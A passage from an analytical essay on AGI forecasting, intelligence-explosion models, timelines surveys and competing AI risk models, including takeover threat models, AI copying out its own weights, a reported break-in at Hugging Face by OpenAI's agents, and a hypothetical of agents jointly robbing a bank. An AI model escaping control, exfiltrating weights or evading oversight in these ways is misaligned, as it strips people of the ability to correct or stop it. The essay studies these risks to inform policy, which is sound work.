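| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but every range except the last includes values both above and below 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

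Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. Their inputs, averaged from Ho and Whitfill's results, imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That assumption is generous, since researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate of progress, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months with the same r.

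The most serious objection is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. When Ho and Whitfill allow for this, the effective returns fall to about a third of their original value, so even 1.89 would become roughly 0.6. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their data allow an explosion if small experiments are enough, because extra researchers can then make up for scarce computing power. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, computing power becomes the bottleneck. Past software gains may also have depended on growing hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some innovations help only at large scale, but calls the evidence for this bottleneck shaky.

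A compute bottleneck could prevent endless acceleration but still allow a large one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out one version of the bottleneck objection, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that rate, a year's worth of progress would take about 12 days.

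The time each cycle of the feedback loop takes also limits growth. In the formula, doublings can become arbitrarily short, so with r = 1.2 efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that this cannot happen if each cycle takes at least some fixed time. A developer that needs three months to train each new model gets only four generations a year, however good its researchers are. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because the improvement factor can increase with each generation. Ord warns that such large jumps would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI causes.

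Tadepalli objects to treating all research ability as one quantity. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires sufficient returns on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do slow progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both exceed 1 in only 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

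These models don't need a universal scale of intelligence. Ord points out that most of them describe an "efficiency explosion", with more AI workers instead of smarter ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines its central variable as research capability, "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". So a pluralist can accept that AI research might accelerate sharply. But the argument for catastrophe also requires abilities such as strategy and persuasion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, treats whether gains transfer to other domains as an open question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

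### AI 2027 and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed story of such an explosion in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research. A superhuman coder arrives in early 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Superhuman AI researchers follow within months, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of AI.

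The authors never agreed on these dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

Their forecasts then moved later, before moving partway back. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and expected superintelligence around 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder, so the new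 dates aren't strictly comparable with the original ones.

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress had been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. This is a respectable record, but the explosion in the scenario starts after mid-2026, so progress so far fits both a coming threshold and continued steady growth.

The same update explains why the group now relies less on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The group prefers to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and would be 20 with an Automated Coder, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone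 around May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the upper end of METR's measured range, would add another year. METR thinks its measurements were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study.

### Milestones that replace AGI

The AI Futures Project still forecasts something like AGI, which it calls "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" and defines as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But in its model, the project focuses most on the Automated Coder, because AI that can program can contribute to further AI research.

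In a January 2026 post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes forecasting a very different milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI, which in the age of language models "practically begs to be watered down". If every human died, a self-sufficient AI population could keep running and making copies of itself indefinitely. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

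The milestone bears directly on extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would soon shut down too. But Cotra acknowledges that AI systems could take over before the milestone, by manipulating or coercing people into doing the physical work. The milestone also depends on how widely people deploy AI and robots, so it measures power as well as capability. That partly answers the objection that threshold arguments rest on confusing the two.

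"Recursive self-improvement" is a less precise substitute. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how the phrase became popular on social media after Anthropic reported productivity gains from AI. Some people apply it to any case where AI helps improve AI, which already happens. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without people. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by METR researchers, drops it as a technical term because it has so many definitions. The paper asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human labour or computing power, and concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

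### From the premises to the measures

If nobody can correct a mistake after the threshold, alignment has to work before anyone crosses it. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimates that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, the obstacle is missing knowledge, which researchers need time to acquire.

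The case for a halt adds three assumptions: alignment research will not be ready in time, nobody can tell in advance where the threshold lies, and a single developer who crosses it endangers everyone. Because of the third assumption, the halt would have to be international, since a country that stopped alone would still be endangered by developers elsewhere. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises the proposal as delaying superintelligence everywhere until its alignment is guaranteed. MIRI's online supplement to the book includes a draft treaty.

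A halt would delay medical and other benefits. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but argue that rushing would destroy the benefits along with everything else. Their argument holds only if the risk is as high as they believe. People who think tests could reveal the threshold in time have reason to prefer a pause at a set level of capability, which would delay those benefits less.

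Security measures follow from the same premises. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model. A halt or a cautious developer's lead therefore achieves little if a rival can steal the weights or the AI can copy them out. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to run some automated research systems on networks with no outside connection. The *Q2.5* update judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. Stolen models can also help criminals, so securing the weights is useful even if no threshold exists.

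The case for deterrence depends on a threshold in power, but it doesn't require AI to be misaligned. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the threat of sabotage may discourage the attempt. This form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, agrees that imminent superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone who isn't developing it, but notes that MAIM relies on various assumptions.

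The possibility of an intelligence explosion gives even people who are unsure whether r is above 1 a reason to support measures aimed at AI research itself. Much of the automation of AI research happens inside companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how much research AI does and how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about an explosion. The options Ord lists include limits on how much capability may rise per month, enforced pauses at set levels, and bans on some forms of self-improvement. Governments could not design such rules during an explosion, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for settling some questions in advance, such as how to share power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use the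 rules to slow down every company except a favoured one.

The expected length of the dangerous period also affects which measures are most useful. If near-human systems would become superintelligent within weeks, almost all the safety work has to be done before they exist, and a halt is easier to justify. If the transition would take three years, researchers could study those systems and use them for alignment research, so preparing for that period might save more lives than trying to prevent it.

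## Risk models that need no threshold and the measures they favour

People who reject AGI as a milestone disagree about what AI might do. Some expect decades of manageable change, some think AI is already doing its most important harm, and others expect a catastrophe that builds up without a sudden jump in capability. One researcher who has long expected continuous progress now puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at around 10 percent. None of these views depends on AI reaching a threshold of general intelligence, though several of these people expect a point after which society could not recover.

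### AI as a normal technology

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nobody would have a reason to act differently if a company announced AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which either explodes or doesn't, so the Manhattan Project's scientists could see whether they had succeeded. The bomb also affected the war at once. With AI, they argue, no level of capability stands out as the one that matters, and a new system has little effect until people adapt their work to it.

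That adaptation is slow. A company has to find a useful product, train its staff and reorganise their work, while legislators decide what to allow. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread for these reasons, and even during the Industrial Revolution economies grew by less than 3 percent a year on average. In their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to cause familiar harms, such as accidents, misuse and growing inequality, and they expect people to have time to respond.

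Kapoor and Narayanan argue that predictions of catastrophe confuse capability with power. An AI system's capability is its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while its power, meaning its ability to change the world, depends on what people let it do. Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both. Proving an unsolved theorem takes only capability, but ordering materials or directing an experiment also takes permission. Likewise, no AI can do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that no level of capability makes losing control inevitable. They think companies have strong business reasons to keep AI under supervision and want regulators to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

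Their policy advice follows from the slow timetable. A government can't sensibly run a Manhattan Project for AGI, because it wouldn't know when the project had succeeded. They argue that export controls on AI chips hold China back by a few months at most. If AI takes 20 years to spread through an economy, a six-month lead is 2.5 percent of that period. They would rather governments helped businesses adopt AI productively and safely, and businesses tested each use before relying on it.

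The AI Snake Oil essay allows one exception. If AI could speed up AI research without limit, its impact might jump even while wider adoption stayed slow, so the essay calls for early warning of recursive self-improvement. This exception is large because most of the reasons for slow diffusion hardly apply inside an AI company. A company that builds a better research system can use it first, without new customers or regulatory approval.

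The break-in at Hugging Face showed that the distinction between capability and power also becomes less reassuring as capability rises. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that better security would have stopped OpenAI's agents. But then human control depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which depends partly on how capable the attackers are. Another critic, oliviahelens, suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the longer essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that diffusion will be fast.

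In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan called even a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. But by November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani had announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and in the announcement they described advanced AI as transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, previously the exception, is now first on their research agenda. They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit its effects.

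Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first, which includes many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, assumes that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. The second recognizes the obstacles but treats existing institutions as fixed. On new medicines, for example, the first group promises rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make the trials faster.

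They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of them. Prioritising resilience is sensible if people can recover from most harms, but it is much less useful against a permanent loss of control.

### Present harms and concentrated power

Other critics think talk of AGI does damage now, whether or not anyone ever builds it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and argue that pursuing AGI makes each one worse.

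| Trap | How it works |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build. |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals make claims hard to refute, as when researchers say that a model which links objects to their surroundings has "imagination". |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice about which abilities matter as a purely technical one. |
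| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides the goal, such as a top score on a popular benchmark. |
| Generality debt | Developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without large computers have little say. |

Some of these traps lead to faulty products. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres point out that this is hard to do for a system advertised for use in any environment. A hospital can test a chest X-ray tool on its own patients' scans, but it has no similar test for "intelligence". According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, developers already sell software that predicts how individual defendants or job applicants will behave, often without adequate evidence that it works.

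Other traps concern who sets the field's goals. The largest companies have an advantage, because training a leading model takes so much computing power that even top universities can't compete with them. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, in *How AI Fails Us*, trace the problem to a mistaken view of intelligence. They consider intelligence social, a matter of people working together, and object to the aim of building autonomous machines that outperform humans. They think this aim tends to concentrate power and resources in "an engineering elite", and they prefer tools that help people create and cooperate.

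Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the criticism from AGI to AI itself. In Bender's account, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop needed a label that would tie together several unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. The label now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and recommend products, and others that their makers claim can identify criminals from photographs. Grouping these programs under one label suggests that one technology can do all these things.

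Because the harm is current, the remedies can start now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many different ones, and involve the people whom their products will affect. They suggest spreading computing power across a wider range of projects instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They call this pluralism, meaning pluralism about research goals, which someone can support without being an intelligence pluralist. They doubt that a better definition of AGI, such as the DeepMind scale, would be enough, because the word has so many utopian and dystopian associations that interested parties could keep using it to ask for more power and money.

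These criticisms of the word "AGI" leave open how powerful the systems will become. A company that exaggerates and defines its goals badly can still build something dangerous. Bender's point about the label also applies less well to recent language models than to the older programs on the list, because a single model can now translate, write software and look up a chess engine when asked to play. People who speak of one technology are therefore partly right.

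Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the left has chosen to hate, mock and ignore AI, leaving the debate about it to the right. This political objection hardly applies to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want more people to take part in decisions about AI. Their measures would be worth having even if larger dangers lie ahead. But testing each product for its intended use would not catch a system that does harm inside the company before it becomes a product.

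### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control through gradual change, even if capability never jumps and no AI plans a takeover.

The argument starts from why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and the systems need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, so companies do well by making things that people want. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a similar reason to look after them. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, companies and the state would both have less reason to serve people. People could still vote, but they would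 have less bargaining power.

Competition would push everyone in this direction. A company that has a person approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Companies can copy an AI system cheaply and run it day and night, and they face far fewer rules for using AI than for employing people. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people even less competitive.

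People can lose economic influence without becoming poorer at first. Suppose wages total 60 in an economy of 100, and the economy grows tenfold while wages stay the same. Workers can buy as much as before, but their share of income has fallen from 60 to 6 percent, and they have less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that many people can no longer afford basic necessities.

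Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop this loss of influence even if they noticed it, because AI would weaken all of their defences at once. Voters might ask the state to protect wages, for example, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of their growing wealth influencing politicians and public opinion. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, since perfectly obedient systems could still replace people in every role. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find ways to measure how much influence people have lost, to protect what remains, and to understand how whole societies of people and AI systems behave. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss.

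This contradicts Kapoor and Narayanan, who think businesses will want to supervise AI. Each side is probably right about some industries. An airline has reason to be careful because it will lose customers if unsupervised software causes a crash. A trading firm gains more from speed, and other people may bear much of the losses from its mistakes.

### Accumulating damage and the capacity to repair it

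In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of gradual catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up until society collapses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the harms in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario as manipulation by AI assistants; threats to digital, biological and information security; surveillance and the erosion of trust; economic disruption; and violations of rights.

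A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a steady flow of harm can have a sudden result. Suppose AI adds a units of new damage every year, and society repairs a share q of the existing damage:

damage next year = (1 − q) × damage this year + a

Damage then levels off at a / q. If society collapses at 10 units, the outcome depends on both numbers:

| New damage per year (a) | Share repaired per year (q) | Damage levels off at | Outcome |
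|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 15 | Collapse in year 5 |
| 3 | 40% | 7.5 | No collapse |
| 6 | 40% | 15 | Collapse in year 3 |

The AI does not change suddenly in any of these cases. Limits on harmful uses reduce a, and the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend raises q. Kasirzadeh's scenario is worse than the one in the first row because accumulating damage also makes repair harder, which lowers q.

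Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that worsens the harm but leaves out feedback that would slow it. Society in their scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people who saw a threat in the past have organised, fought back and changed the course of technologies. The value of q in the calculation above might therefore rise as the damage becomes obvious.

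People also react to what they expect. Customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks that expecting a technological singularity could likewise cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, but it gives limited comfort, because social conflict can worsen a crisis as well as stop it.

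### General capability from many agents

K. Eric Drexler described a different gradual route in 2019, arguing that broad capability might come from many AI services, each with a limited task, instead of from one agent with its own goals. He saw this partly as a way to get the benefits of very capable AI without building a single system that might take over.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) take up the idea but find it less reassuring. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In the same way, a company can design, build and sell an airliner, although no employee could do all of that alone.

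Testing agents individually may miss what they can do as a group. For example, one agent might be good at finding software flaws, another at writing convincing messages and a third at moving money. Together they could rob a bank, even if each had passed its own safety test. It is also hard to predict when a group will gain new abilities, because this can happen when somebody connects existing agents in a new way, which a company that tests only its new models would not notice.

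Tomašev and colleagues therefore want developers to oversee the network as well as the agents in it. They propose that agents trade with one another in closed or partly closed markets, with audits and a record of each agent's reputation. However, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that strict safety certification can make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so customers may choose uncertified agents instead. The proposal depends on customers or regulators refusing to deal with uncertified agents.

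### Continuous, fast and dangerous

Gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay discusses Tom Davidson's model, which predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

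Paul Christiano has held a similar view for years. In 2018 he expected a "slow" take-off, meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled in one year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 percent a year, more than six times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

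In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He compared the odds to a coin flip if AI development continues as fast as possible, but hopes they are lower because governments may slow it down.

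He was more specific when speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Without a slowdown, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If superintelligence is the only route to a takeover, these figures imply it would lead to one well over 30 percent of the time. They are rough personal estimates, but they show he thinks superintelligence could arrive without a takeover.

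Christiano's view still shares some features with the threshold models. He expects an intelligence explosion and thinks people will probably lose control of the systems they are building at some point during it. But his view doesn't require any one invention or model to mark the start of the danger.

His main proposal is that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Better security would take at least months and possibly a year, and he admits that few people share his view. He has also called for an ability to slow or stop AI (Gibbs, 2026,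 *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). A pause of this kind is less demanding than the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because it could end before anyone has solved alignment.

Christiano's case is weakest on timing. Constantin reports that Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results, which AI systems produced in about a month, as evidence of recent acceleration. These results are impressive, but computers can check mathematical answers, and progress on open-ended work is harder to establish. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow an intelligence explosion. Even if his dates are too early, his case for better security remains strong, because good security takes months to build and no one knows when it will be needed most.

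Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also assumes that AI progress will be continuous but allows that it could be very fast. Its assumption of "approximate continuity" is that general capability does not jump far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. This lets researchers test safety methods on current models and correct their mistakes as capability grows, so the methods don't have to work for arbitrarily capable AI from the start.

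However, the plan makes no such assumption about calendar time, because AI may speed up research. That leaves a gap in the reassurance. Suppose a company spends three months testing each model while its researchers continue to work on the next one. During the tests, the time horizon of the company's best model grows by this factor:

growth during testing = 2^(testing time / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth during three months of testing |
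|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 11 days | about 320 times |

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the pace METR now estimates for public models, the testers are studying a system fairly close to the newest one. At 11 days, ten times that pace, their results describe a system hundreds of times weaker than the newest one, although progress is just as smooth. So continuity helps safety researchers only if their tests speed up along with capability, or if the company waits for them. The DeepMind plan partly reflects this. It calls for foresight, measures that respond to early signs of acceleration, and wider safety margins when progress is less predictable.

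### Do views of intelligence predict safety priorities?

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that researchers' views of intelligence influence which AI dangers they fear. Realists, who see intelligence as a single capacity, expect AI that keeps improving to pass humans on the same scale and become able to pursue its goals in every domain. They worry most about superintelligence, look for alignment methods that work everywhere, and support international standards and rules based on general capability. Pluralists, who see intelligence as many capacities, think each system brings its own dangers, such as bias in criminal justice, misinformation or lost jobs. They want safety measures for each use, like the EU AI Act's rules for different applications. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that many researchers hold mixed views and worry about both kinds of danger.

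Some well-known people fit the pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards realism and fear superintelligence, while Bender denies that AI is one coherent thing and concentrates on present harms. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and Oldenburg and colleagues treat the AI risks a person focuses on as one of eight signs that the person is a realist or a pluralist. Sorting researchers by all eight signs would therefore produce a link between views of intelligence and views of risk partly by definition. A fair test would sort them by the other seven signs and then compare the groups' priorities.

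Several of the works above also break the pattern. Kasirzadeh starts with a typical pluralist list of separate, local harms and ends with the collapse of civilisation. Tomašev and colleagues worry about AGI even though no single system in their scenario has general intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues need AI to outcompete people in almost every role, but different systems with nothing in common could do that. Kapoor and Narayanan break the pattern in the other direction, because they accept that AI capabilities can be general and treat capability as a property of the system itself, yet don't make superintelligence their main concern.

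Christiano and the DeepMind plan are a different kind of counterexample. Both focus on very capable general systems, as Oldenburg and colleagues would expect of realists, but both also predict continuous progress. They show that someone can give up the threshold view without becoming less worried.

Two other beliefs account for the differences better: how fast the harm will come, and whether people could recover from it.

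| Risk model | Speed | Can people recover? | Main priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as normal technology | Decades | Usually | Resilience and careful adoption |
| Present harms | Already happening | Often, but concentrated power may last | Specific goals, testing and participation |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual, no date | Not after a certain point | Protecting human influence |
| Accumulating damage | Gradual, no date | Not after a collapse | Keeping institutions able to absorb shocks |
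| Patchwork AGI | Depends on how agents connect | Uncertain | Oversight of networks |
| Christiano | Months to a few years | No | Security and a pause |

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Kulveit and colleagues that AI will change society gradually, but they disagree about whether people will stay in charge. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend adopting AI with supervision, while Kulveit and colleagues look for ways to keep people from becoming unnecessary. Christiano shares Kulveit and colleagues' fear of a permanent loss of control but expects it much sooner, so he asks companies to stop part of their work now. Kulveit and colleagues ask instead for research into a process that nobody yet knows how to measure.

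A few prominent works can refute a strict rule, but they can't show how common the exceptions are. These works also suggest which evidence would change people's priorities. Kapoor and Narayanan would have little reason to abandon their advice if intelligence were proved to be a single capacity. They would have a much better reason if companies that removed human supervision regularly outperformed those that kept it, or if AI research inside the leading companies began to produce results faster than anyone could test them.

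## What surveys and forecasts show about AGI views, timelines and risk

In large surveys, people's views of AGI are only weakly linked to their timelines, fears and priorities. Researchers who consider AGI inevitable are more likely than others to name extinction as their main worry, but nearly all of them name something else. They are also keener to develop AI quickly. Forecast dates for AGI are even harder to compare, because a small change in a question can move the answer by decades.

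### How wording moves the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran it in autumn 2023. One question, which 1,714 people answered, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, put to 774 people, asked the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

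An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions were also about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Yet the answers were 69 years apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported a large gap in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, who gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task within about 45 years and every occupation within 122 years.

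Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens. Before the occupations question, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected machines to take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

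Forecasts also varied with the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. The 50 percent point for machines doing every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

Answers to questions about risk are also inconsistent. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group gave a median estimate of 10 percent that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause that outcome.

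More recent surveys use other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* gives the answers of 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risks, such as extinction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the views of people who had entered an earlier round of its forecasting exercise.

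| Who answered | What must happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Machines can do over 90% of the job roles of 2025, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
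| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI on the market beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project's forecasters | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

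The institute's dates are easy to misread because they assume that most of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80 percent. Someone who held both of the experts' median views, on that chance and on the date, would see only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and would reach even odds in the late 2050s. The question also resolves on the panel's opinion, so forecasters have to predict what other panelists will accept as AGI.

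Definitions alone don't explain the spread in the table. The safety leaders' definition includes building work and hairdressing, and one of them would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The institute's experts left out physical work, yet their date is 17 years later than the safety leaders'. This may be partly because they had to imagine AI beating strong professionals in every office job, but the two groups also consist of very different people. Separating the two effects would require asking both groups the same question.

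A lower capability threshold doesn't always produce an earlier forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median answer was 2060, almost the same as the 2016 survey's date for machines that could do every task.

### The AAAI survey and what has happened since

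The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About 67 percent worked in universities and 19 percent in companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose a priority, 77 percent chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent chose pursuing AGI directly.

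In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) uses both results to argue that policymakers should stop planning around AGI. But neither question was about when AGI would arrive. Someone could expect a new method to produce AGI within five years and still call scaling inadequate. The 77 percent could include both people who think AGI is a meaningless goal and people who think it would kill everyone. The result is good evidence that a mostly academic group did not want AGI to be the field's main goal, but it doesn't show why.

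Events since then have weakened the 76 percent's prediction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress that have all kept working: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and better software for agents. But nobody can score the AAAI prediction cleanly, because the respondents may not have counted all four as "current approaches", and people who have used the same model disagree about whether it is AGI. The 77 percent expressed a preference, which faster progress can't refute.

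### Whether belief in AGI predicts worries and priorities

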